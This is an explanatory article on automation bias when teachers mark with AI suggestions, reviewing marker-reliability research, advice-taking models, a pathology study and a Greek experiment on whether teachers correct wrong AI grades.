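# Automation bias in AI-assisted grading and tutoring, and how feedback prompts change marking consistency

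## Why markers disagree and where AI suggestions enter

Marking, or grading, means reading what a student has written and assigning it a mark, usually against a rubric (written criteria with points or levels attached). Some teachers, tutors and examiners now do this with a mark, verdict or comment from an AI system in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such a suggestion instead of checking for oneself, including when the suggestion is wrong. Early research on it dealt mostly with aviation, where an engine has either failed or not, regardless of what the warning light shows. Marking has no comparable fact to check against, so one person's mark is usually compared with another's, and experienced markers can differ by a great deal.

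In 1994, Newstead and Dennis asked 14 experienced psychology examiners, all of whom also served as external examiners on other courses, to mark the same six undergraduate scripts. One essay got 85 from one examiner and 50 from another. In *Double Marking Revisited*, Brooks (2004) equates the 85 with an excellent first in the British degree system and the 50 with the border between a second and a third.

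That essay was the most extreme case, but ordinary disagreement isn't small either. Brooks also describes an Australian biology examination in which Lucas (1971) had six examiners mark the same 44 scripts from 0 to 6, with 0 reserved for answers that missed the question altogether. All six gave the same mark to only one script. Twelve scripts got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another.

How closely markers agree depends a lot on the subject. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, cite British mathematics papers from 1977 on which the original marks and the re-marks correlated at 0.98 or higher, where 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall in perfect step. For one English paper at A-level (the examinations British students take at about 18), the figure was 0.73. Marks averaged over several units are also more consistent than marks for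 a single unit. When Dracup (1997) averaged psychology students' marks across all their units, first and second markers correlated at 0.93, even though their marks on some optional units showed no significant correlation. The organisers of a "Big Marking Experiment", described in Times Higher Education's *Here's a shock*, concluded that academics mostly agree about what a piece of work deserves.

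These findings conflict less than they seem to. Errors in single marks partly cancel in a total of many marks from many markers, but only if the markers err independently. A suggestion that every marker sees can lead them to err in the same direction.

### Three sources of disagreement

Classical test theory, the most common statistical account of examination marks, writes an observed mark as a true score plus an error, X = T + E. It puts every kind of error into the one term E. For marking it helps to split that term:

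error = the marker's severity + the marker's reaction to this particular script + the marker's state on the day

Severity is a stable tendency to mark lower or higher than others, and it is the easiest source of disagreement to correct. If a teacher gives everyone four marks fewer than a colleague does, the students' ranking doesn't change, and an exam board that knows this can add the marks back. Retraining does little to remove severity. Lunz and O'Neil (1997), reviewed by Meadows and Billington, found that most judges kept their level of leniency over a ten-year period even though they retrained before each session.

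Adjusting a marker's scores by a constant can't fix a disagreement over particular scripts, where one marker prefers the first essay and another the second. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, studied which characteristics 24 experienced British assessors in four subjects noticed when distinguishing between students' performances. The assessors chose different criteria, ranked them differently and scored them differently. According to Times Higher Education, nine of the 20 assignments were ranked best by one assessor and worst by another, and all six assessors agreed on the rank of only one. Differences in severity can't produce this result, since a harsh marker and a lenient one with the same taste would rank the work in the same order.

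The same marker's scoring can also change over time. White (1984), cited in Meadows and Billington's review, reported on readers at California State University who scored two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale where a 3 failed and a 4 passed. The two scores matched in 20 per cent of cases and differed by at least two points in 42 per cent. Scoring can also drift within a week. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 examiners of writing for seven days and found that the severity of ten of them differed significantly between the first day and the last.

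It is unclear how common such drift is. *Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, tested a belief among senior examiners that accuracy falls as the marking period goes on. Meadows and Billington report that the study's A-level English data showed only minor changes in severity. An average essay also tends to get a lower mark after a run of good essays than after a run of poor ones. Hughes and colleagues (1983) warned some markers about this contrast effect, but those markers showed it about as strongly as the rest. This is a discouraging precedent for trying to correct a bias by warning people about it.

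### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how closely different markers' marks for the same work match. Accuracy is how close marks are to a benchmark, which in a study of AI assistance must not depend on the AI's suggestion. Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, explains that "marking reliability" covers both ideas, since examiners may agree with one another or with a definitive mark. The definitive mark is usually the principal examiner's. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* describes the reasons for this as mainly practical, such as having one person with the authority to settle disputes.

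The table shows an invented benchmark for four essays, the marks two teachers give them when working alone, and the marks both teachers would give if they accepted AI suggestions that are eight marks too high.

| Script | Benchmark | Teacher A alone | Teacher B alone | Both teachers, following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 52 | 45 | 56 |
| 2 | 56 | 53 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | 61 | 72 |
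| 4 | 72 | 69 | 74 | 80 |

When the teachers mark alone, they differ from each other by six marks on average, and each is three marks from the benchmark. Both give an average mark of 60, so they are equally severe and disagree only over particular scripts. With the AI, they agree perfectly but are eight marks from the benchmark. Averaging the two teachers' marks widens this gap in accuracy. The mean of their independent marks is within half a mark of the benchmark on every script, because A's and B's errors happen to point in opposite directions, while the mean of their identical AI-assisted marks is still off by eight. An error that enters many markers' marks from one source is a shared error, and averaging can't remove it. If the AI had been right to within a mark, the same deference would have improved both agreement and accuracy, so a rise in agreement alone doesn't show whether marking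 has become more accurate.

The usual statistics don't help much either. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them. In the table, the AI's marks correlate perfectly with the benchmark, compared with 0.94 for teacher A and 0.96 for teacher B, so the AI looks the best of the three even though its marks are eight out. Cohen's kappa measures how often two markers give the same grade beyond what is expected by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. It reflects a constant difference between two markers but not an error they share. The choice of statistic can also reverse the conclusion. Meadows and Billington cite Stemler's (2004) demonstration that two judges can agree 96 per cent of the time while their ratings correlate at only 0.39.

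British examiners argued about marker disagreement long before AI, as Brooks recounts. Wiseman (1949) had teams of four mark each composition independently and added up the marks. He valued the markers' different views of the work, so he didn't want them to agree too closely. Cox (1967) objected that the total was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner (1969) replied that the objection holds only where self-consistent markers barely agree with one another about the scripts. If they agree reasonably well, he argued, the total expresses a real consensus and becomes more reliable as the team grows. His defence depends on the markers judging separately, so if all four have seen the same AI-suggested mark, their total may be little more reliable than a single marker's judgement.

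### Following a suggestion and rejecting it

Anchoring occurs when a number that a marker has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. A 70 pencilled on a script by a colleague can anchor a marker as well as a 70 from an AI. This is why there is a distinction between blind marking, where the marker cannot see an earlier mark or comments, and sighted marking, where they can. Automation bias arises only from machine output, but that output need not include a number. For example, a teacher shows automation bias by passing on an AI's false claim that a proof has a gap in it.

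Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. If a teacher would have given an essay 60 but settles on 66 after seeing an AI's 70, either could explain the change, or the teacher may have reread the essay and decided it deserved a higher mark. Separating anchoring from automation bias requires a comparison with other teachers who see the same 70 but believe it came from a person.

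Markers over-rely on AI when they follow a wrong suggestion, such as a false criticism (an error of commission), or overlook a real mistake because the AI didn't flag it (an error of omission). Under-reliance means rejecting a correct suggestion, and it often comes from algorithm aversion, a distrust of automated advice. Trust in an automated aid tends to drop after its first visible failure and to recover slowly, so one absurd comment may lead a marker to ignore the AI's suggestions for the rest of the pile.

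The rate at which teachers override an AI does not show whether they accept its wrong marks or reject its correct ones. A teacher who changes one suggested mark in five may be changing the wrong ones, and only comparison with an independent benchmark would show this.

### Where the AI enters

In the most direct arrangement, the AI marks first, and the teacher opens the script with the suggested mark beside it and confirms or changes it. All such marking is sighted, which gives automation bias the most opportunity to affect the final mark. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, credit automated scoring with saving teachers time and giving students faster and more consistent feedback. Scoring can be consistent in this sense and still produce the eight-mark error in the table.

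The AI can also mark second, as a check: a person marks the script without seeing the AI's mark, the AI marks the same script, and a person reviews it if the two marks differ by more than a set amount. Exam boards already use such a limit, which Meadows and Billington describe as the "marking tolerance", the amount by which an examiner's mark can differ from a senior colleague's and still count as accurate. One study reported a tolerance of 6 marks out of 120 for English coursework at GCSE (the examinations taken at about 16). According to Tes' *Majority of teachers need AI training to boost confidence*, the exam board AQA planned a trial of AI as quality assurance for human marking, starting with how well AI marks match those of senior markers. Using the AI as a check keeps the first mark independent, but the AI can still influence the review if the board returns the script to the same examiner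 with the AI's mark attached.

With drafted feedback, the AI writes comments for the student, and the teacher or tutor uses, edits or discards them. Even without a mark, a comment that an argument "lacks evidence" implies a level on the rubric, so a teacher who reads it before deciding on a mark has already seen the AI's assessment of the work.

With routing, the software marks scripts when its confidence is high and sends the doubtful ones to a person. No marker sees the errors the software makes with high confidence, so whoever set the confidence threshold is the one who trusted it too much.

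### Three things called prompts

The word "prompt" is easily misunderstood in discussions of marking because it covers messages to different readers. A feedback prompt is a message to the marker. It asks them to do something before they settle a mark, such as write down their own mark, or tells them how their marks compare with colleagues' marks or with a benchmark.

A model prompt is the set of instructions given to the AI, including the rubric and perhaps some sample answers or a request to be strict. In discussing the generation of test questions, Bulut and colleagues warn that vague or leading prompts can bias a model's output. If the same is true of marking, one badly worded instruction could shift the suggested mark for every teacher who uses the tool.

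Drafted feedback is written for the student, and people may call it a prompt because it prompts the student to revise. Rewording it does not change the marker's procedure or the AI's instructions.

### How many teachers mark with AI

Most schoolteachers have now used AI, but few of them mark with it. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 American teachers in April and May, found that 62 per cent had used AI in their work. Of those users, 69 per cent had made quizzes or other classroom materials with it, but only 15 per cent, or about 9 per cent of all the teachers polled, had used it for grading or written feedback. Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026) covers a YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers in June. Kenney reports in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests* that only 8 per cent of the AI users in that poll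 marked or graded with it. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the American question included written feedback and the British one apparently didn't.

Trends in AI use differ by country. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, puts use among American school educators at 59 per cent last year. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that it has held steady. In Britain, weekly use doubled in a year, according to Bett.

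These figures probably understate how often markers see an AI verdict. Ipsos also asked about software that estimates whether a student's text is machine-written. Among teachers who had tried it, 26 per cent relied on it at least a little when grading. They make up roughly one in seven of all teachers polled, a larger share than those who used AI directly for grading or feedback. None of these polls covers university teaching assistants.

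The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2023) allows teachers in England to mark and give feedback with AI, but leaves final responsibility with them and their school or college. The department's training materials restrict AI to "low-stakes" marking and tell teachers always to check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. American teachers often have less guidance. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that 58 per cent of 2,069 public school teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among teachers who had guidance on grading, 54 per cent said that it neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

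## How a suggested mark pulls a human mark

When a teacher has the final say over a mark suggested by AI, their judgement has four steps: reading the work, forming a first mark, comparing it with the suggested mark and adjusting. Teachers don't always follow this order, and they may skip steps. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 54 before opening the essay may never form their own mark, and a teacher in a hurry may accept the 54 after skimming the first page.

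### The weight on the suggestion

Psychologists model the adjustment as a weighted average of the marker's own first mark and the suggestion:

final = (1 − w) × own mark + w × suggestion

Here w is the weight on the suggestion, the share of the distance from the own mark to the suggested mark that the final mark travels. Solving for it gives:

w = (final − own mark) / (suggestion − own mark)

If a teacher first gives an essay 62, then sees the AI's suggested mark of 54 and settles on 58, the mark has moved four of the eight points towards the suggestion, so w = −4 / −8 = 0.5. If the teacher had kept the 62, w would be 0, and if they had adopted the 54, it would be 1. A teacher who distrusts the AI might raise the mark to 66, which gives w = −0.5.

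The formula comes from research on how people take advice. In 1995 Sniezek and Buckley introduced a procedure called the judge-advisor system. As Treffenstädt (2017) describes it in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, a person makes an estimate, receives someone else's estimate and then makes a final one. In many of these experiments no adviser is present, and the advice is a number from a computer or an earlier study, similar to what a teacher gets from marking software.

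When the teacher's first mark and the suggested mark are close together, w becomes erratic. A teacher who goes from 62 to 64 after seeing a suggested 63 has a w of 2, which overstates their reliance on the AI. Researchers often trim such values to between 0 and 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that trimming can mask how far people really move. They use a variant that divides the size of the change by that size plus the remaining distance to the suggestion. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. For the teacher who moved from 62 to 66, away from the AI's 54, it gives 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, the same as for a teacher who moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's mark.

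An average w can also mislead, because people often choose between their own judgement and the advice instead of compromising. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues found this in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which analysed over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised with it. An average w of 0.5 could therefore come from ten teachers who each go halfway, or from five who ignore the AI and five who copy it. If the suggestion is eight marks too low and all ten teachers initially had the right mark, the first group all end up four marks too low, while the second has five teachers with the right mark and five who are eight marks too low.

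The value of w also depends on the method of averaging. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, notes that fitting one weight to all the data gives more influence to cases where the advice is far from the first estimate. If a teacher moves two marks towards the AI on each of two essays, with gaps of two and twenty marks, the values of w are 1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.55, but a single least-squares fit gives 0.11.

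### Three causes of a positive w

A marker may move towards a suggestion because a second opinion is worth having. If the marker's errors and the AI's are independent, and neither marks systematically high or low, the final mark has the smallest expected squared error when:

best w = marker's error variance / (marker's error variance + AI's error variance)

Error variance is the average squared error. If the marker and the AI are equally accurate, the best w is 0.5. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe an earlier comparison in which averaging two estimates beat choosing between them in most situations. If the marker's errors typically run to six marks and the AI's to three, the best w rises to 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8. If the marker is typically three marks out and the AI suggests eight marks too many on every script, the best w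 falls to 9 / (9 + 64), or about 0.12, assuming the marker doesn't know about the extra eight marks and so can't subtract them. Whether a given w is too high or too low therefore depends on how accurate the marker and the AI are.

Most people give too little weight to advice that is as good as their own judgement. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. An AI that gives a paragraph of reasons with its mark may reduce that difference.

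Anchoring also makes w positive, even when the marker doesn't think the suggestion is any good. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A difference of 55 points on the wheel moved the median estimate by 20, a pull of 36 per cent, which is almost the same as the 37 per cent that Bailey and colleagues report for a neutral adviser. We therefore can't tell from the size of w alone whether a marker found the suggestion informative.

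Both causes can operate at once. In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), people moved towards advice even when it was introduced to them as useless. The shift remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use of the advice, and the part due to anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was. If that holds for marking, telling teachers that a suggestion is unreliable will lower w but not bring it to zero.

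The remaining cause is a skipped check, which Mosier and Skitka had in mind when they introduced the idea of automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which half of 80 student volunteers flew with an automated aid. Their response rate was far lower than that of the volunteers with only the flight instruments. *Automation*, which compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, attributes omission errors to the aid itself and not to general complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it didn't fail.

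Courtesy can also lead people to follow each other's advice. Treffenstädt cites Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that people give advice a token amount of weight so that the adviser will keep helping. A junior examiner may defer to a senior colleague's mark for a similar reason in sighted second marking. Nobody needs to be polite to marking software, so comparing AI with human advisers can understate the pull specific to machines.

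### How experiments tell the causes apart

To calculate w, researchers need the mark the teacher gave before seeing the suggestion. When the suggestion comes first, the equation has two unknowns, w and the teacher's own mark. A teacher who confirms a suggested 70 might have given the essay 70 anyway, or only 60. Asking the teacher afterwards doesn't settle this, because the suggestion may have influenced the answer. Researchers can still estimate the average w, though not any one teacher's, by showing randomly chosen groups different suggestions for the same essay, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel. If markers who see 54 give 58 on average and markers who see 70 give 66, a 16-mark gap between the suggestions has produced an eight-mark gap between the final marks, so the average w is 0.5.

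Researchers can test whether people tell good advice from bad by giving them deliberately wrong suggestions, as in a test of whether Greek teachers correct wrong AI grades. But following a wrong suggestion isn't always a bias. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) makes this objection to a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the main task of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 per cent. In a second experiment, workers with the AI did better than those without it when its predictions were right, and worse when they were wrong. Anything that made people follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer correct ones.

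Collins argues that people who trust an AI because the experimenters vouched for it are behaving reasonably. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, and concludes that people more often adjust too little towards the AI's suggestion than too much. His objection is much weaker when the error is visible in the work. If the AI praises an essay's conclusion and the essay has no conclusion, a marker who accepts the comment has not checked it against the essay, however accurate the AI is in general. A good experiment therefore mixes correct suggestions with errors that a careful reader would notice.

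Payment for accuracy may help further to distinguish the causes, since it can make people try harder. It made no difference to anchoring in the wheel experiment, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) it made people more likely to override AI advice, and their accuracy improved. AI advice may also displace checking by making people less willing to withhold judgement. In one of the same paper's experiments, when no money was at stake, participants withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent with it. Markers might likewise send fewer doubtful scripts to a senior colleague once the AI has suggested a mark.

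Part of a suggestion's pull can come from trust in machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Average w was 0.45 when the advice was credited to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was credited to other people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so the extra trust made people more accurate. In a later experiment, national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

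This result seems to contradict the 2015 study of algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, but Logg and colleagues point out that people in that study avoided the algorithm only after seeing it make mistakes. They then avoided it even when the alternative was a less accurate human forecaster. Those who hadn't seen it err chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement.

Later evidence on labels is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs, reanalyses data from Vodrahalli and colleagues and finds that people responded about equally to advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human. People's opinions of an adviser also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but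 gave similar amounts to charity whether they had AI advice, human advice or none. How much teachers like a marking tool is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences their marks.

Finally, an experiment needs a group that marks the work twice without any suggestion, because second marks differ from first marks even without one. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 62 on a generous day, when it deserves about 56, and gives it 57 two weeks later. If an AI had suggested 55, the formula would give a w of 5/7, or 0.71, even if the teacher never saw the suggestion. The teacher and the AI came close to the right mark independently, but w would be the same if the suggestion had influenced the teacher.

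### Pathologists with and without AI

The most detailed measurement of this process in experts comes from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye, and they often disagree. Twenty-five of the participants were fully qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images while seeing an AI's prediction, with examples and highlighted cells to explain it. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

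The AI was a real cell-detection program. It was very accurate on about half the images and substantially too high or too low on the rest. The researchers compared every estimate with a benchmark based on experts' annotations of individual cells.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error when working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
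| Fitted weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Fitted weight on the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Estimates were closer to the benchmark with the AI than without it. Across all the data, a regression predicting the expert's final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Unlike w and 1 − w, these weights don't have to add up to exactly 1.

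To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. A judgement was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the benchmark. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7 per cent), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong judgement after seeing a wrong prediction. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to a correct judgement after seeing a correct prediction. Experts who switched to the AI's side of the threshold therefore went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even though the average error fell.

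The 7 per cent is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But experts rarely crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, since the 67 reversals were only 12 per cent of the estimates.

Under time pressure, participants gave more weight to the AI, but the number of overturned judgements did not change. In the first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues concluded that the countdown made automation bias more severe, because the overturned estimates were further from the benchmark. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 19 overturned estimates in each condition and the errors varied so widely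 that chance could easily account for the difference.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The variant of w that ignores direction was 0.06 lower for each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI a little less. Those who were more confident while using it relied on it more, although they may just have felt surer when the AI's number was close to their own.

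A more serious problem with the weights is that no group repeated the task without the AI. The regression would give the AI a weight of nearly 0.5 even if nobody had seen its predictions, provided that an expert's errors in the two rounds were unrelated, the AI was about as accurate as the expert, and the true percentages varied widely. Experts probably repeat some of their errors, which would lower that figure, but 0.44 still probably overstates the pull. The same problem affects the comparison by quality of advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 where its prediction was closer to the benchmark than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 where it was further away. The first group consists of cases where the first estimate was relatively poor, so a fresh look would have improved many of them anyway, and the difference doesn't necessarily show that the experts could tell good predictions from bad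 ones. Some of the 38 overturned judgements may also be ordinary changes of mind near the threshold.

### From tissue to essays

In marking, as in the pathologists' task, experts put a number on something complex and disagree when working alone, and small changes matter most near a boundary. In British degrees, 60 separates an upper from a lower second, so the teacher who went from 62 to 58 lowered the work's class by moving only halfway to the AI's mark. The pathologists saw the AI's prediction on screen during the second round, as markers do in most marking software. The researchers could estimate how much it influenced them only because they had collected the pathologists' own estimates two weeks earlier.

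The size of the effect may not carry over from pathology to essay marking. Tumour cells can be counted, whereas an essay's mark is a matter of judgement. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave neutral advisers more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones, which suggests a stronger pull in marking essays than in marking arithmetic. Reading an essay also takes much longer than looking at an image, so a busy marker has more work to skip. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' real time pressure comes from the number of specimens, not a countdown, and a teacher with 90 scripts to mark faces the same kind of pressure.

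The AI's errors may also differ. The cell detector was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while a language model with a badly worded rubric might mark everyone too generously. Under the weighted-average model, markers who give such an AI a w of 0.5 take on half of its error and halve their disagreement with one another. Two teachers who would have given an essay 52 and 45 move to 54 and 50.5 after seeing a suggested mark of 56. If the essay deserves 48, their average goes from half a mark too high to more than four marks too high, while the gap between them shrinks from seven marks to three and a half.

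## An experiment on whether teachers correct wrong AI grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, gave 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a wrong mark to review, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. This comparison can distinguish automation bias from anchoring. When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

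### What the teachers saw

The researchers recruited teachers through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. The median teacher took 7.2 minutes. Teachers first marked a sample exercise in their own field out of 10, which let the researchers measure how generously each one marked. They then saw another exercise in their subject, with a preset mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing whether each of its five parts was right or wrong. The survey attributed this mark to a colleague for about half the teachers and to an algorithmic grading system for the rest.

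The AI's suggested mark was always 5, and the researchers made it too harsh or too lenient by changing the student's answers. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were right, so the fair mark was 8, three points above the suggestion. In the lenient version, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2, three points below it. Each teacher saw only one version before entering their own mark.

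No AI had marked the work. A focus group of three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist helped design the errors. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to grade exercises to check that current models make similar errors. The work and the mark were identical under both labels, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from what teachers believe about AI and colleagues.

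The main outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. The fair mark comes from the student's answers, so the gap measures accuracy. A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3. Teachers could detect the error from the ticks and crosses on the screen alone.

### Harsh and lenient errors

| | Harsh: 5 suggested, 8 fair | Lenient: 5 suggested, 2 fair |
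|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, colleague label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Raw difference | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Adjusted difference | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

The adjusted differences are between teachers of the same subject in the same county, and allow for characteristics such as age, education and how generously they marked the sample exercise. Goulas and colleagues got similar results when they kept the direction of each gap, when they left out marks beyond the fair one (above 8 or below 2), and when they moved the fair mark by a point.

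According to the abstract, the gap under a harsh suggestion was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. That figure is the adjusted difference divided by the raw average under the colleague label (0.30 / 1.38). The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14 per cent. Random assignment makes both figures reasonable estimates, and adjustment can make the comparison more precise. But the adjustment raises the estimate by half, and the confidence interval runs from about 8 to 36 per cent, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

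The effect is 0.2 or 0.3 of a point out of 10. If every teacher either kept the 5 or gave the fair 8, seven to ten more teachers in every hundred would have kept the 5 when it carried the AI label. The averages don't show whether teachers divided this way. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says the AI label reduces "the likelihood of correction", but a teacher who raises the 5 to a 6 has corrected it and still leaves a gap of 2 points from the fair grade.

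The confidence interval for the lenient version is more than twice as wide as the one for the harsh version and includes 0.30, so the label could have affected lenient marks as much as harsh ones without the experiment detecting it. Goulas and colleagues tested the asymmetry directly by combining both versions in one model, and they report that the label's effect differed significantly between them. The separate estimates give weaker support for a difference. They differ by 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are independent. A difference at least that large would then arise by chance roughly 15 per cent of the time if the label had the same effect in both versions. The combined model may be more precise, for example if results in the two versions vary together within counties. Still, there is stronger evidence that the AI label matters for harsh marks than that it matters only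 for harsh marks.

The trial's public registration, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and doesn't mention separate harsh and lenient versions. Some of the registration is private, so the researchers may have specified the split there. Averaging the two adjusted estimates gives a label effect of about 0.1 of a point with a standard error of about 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero.

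### The pull of any preset mark

The AI label accounts for a small part of the teachers' distance from the fair mark. If every teacher would have given the fair mark without a suggestion, the weight on the suggestion, w, is the distance from the fair mark divided by three. For harsh suggestions, w is 0.46 with the colleague label and 0.53 with the AI label, and for lenient ones it is 0.64 and 0.60. These values are around or above the top of the range that Bailey and colleagues found in advice-taking experiments. Under this assumption, about half of the three-point error remained in the harsh version with either label, and the AI label added 0.07 to 0.10 to w.

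Every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so we don't know how far from 8 or 2 their marks would have been without a suggestion. On the sample exercise, the teachers' marks averaged about 6.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If marks varied that much around the fair mark, the average gap would be nearly 1.8 points even without a suggestion, which is more than either group's gap in the harsh version. This comparison is rough, because the standard deviation combines marks for exercises from different subjects and the ticks should have reduced disagreement, but it shows that a gap of 1.4 isn't in itself evidence of anchoring.

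Goulas and colleagues write that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, citing clusters of marks "at the benchmark grade". But elsewhere in the same discussion, "benchmark" refers to the fair mark. Teachers who gave the fair mark did not follow the suggestion, so a cluster there would be evidence against anchoring.

Teachers might have given a grade between 5 and 8, or between 2 and 5, for several reasons other than anchoring. A 5 is the middle of the scale, where cautious markers tend to end up with or without a suggestion. It is also an impossible total if the exercise's five parts are equally weighted and each is marked right or wrong. An attentive teacher might have taken the 5 as a sign of a mistake, or concluded that the parts had unequal weights and that the one wrong answer was worth a lot. Some teachers also consider a student's circumstances, which could lead them to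 give a weak script 4 instead of 2 out of mercy. One respondent described grading a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year.

General leniency would also distort the comparison between the two versions. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers tended to raise both harsh and lenient marks. As the news site Silicon Canals points out, this brings a mark closer to 8 in the harsh version but takes it further from 2 in the lenient version. This could explain why the gap under the colleague label was 1.93 for lenient errors and only 1.38 for harsh ones, even if teachers trusted the colleague equally in both versions.

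Having each teacher mark the work before seeing the AI grade would have settled much of this. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used that design with 372 Danish primary care doctors, who made decisions about urinary infections before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but some doctors saw it presented as an AI prediction and others as a common dipstick test. Researchers from the Greek experiment have also planned two trials that include unaided teachers for comparison. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), registered by the same team, tests explanations. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), which involves two of the team, measures the spread of marks.

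### Which teachers deferred to the AI

Within the harsh version, the adjusted effect of the AI label was larger in some groups than in others:

| Group | Extra gap with the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.53 |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.49 |
| Under 51 | 0.46 |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 0.44 |
| Men | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.26 |

The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. The difference between men and women was not significant. No group showed a significant effect in the lenient version.

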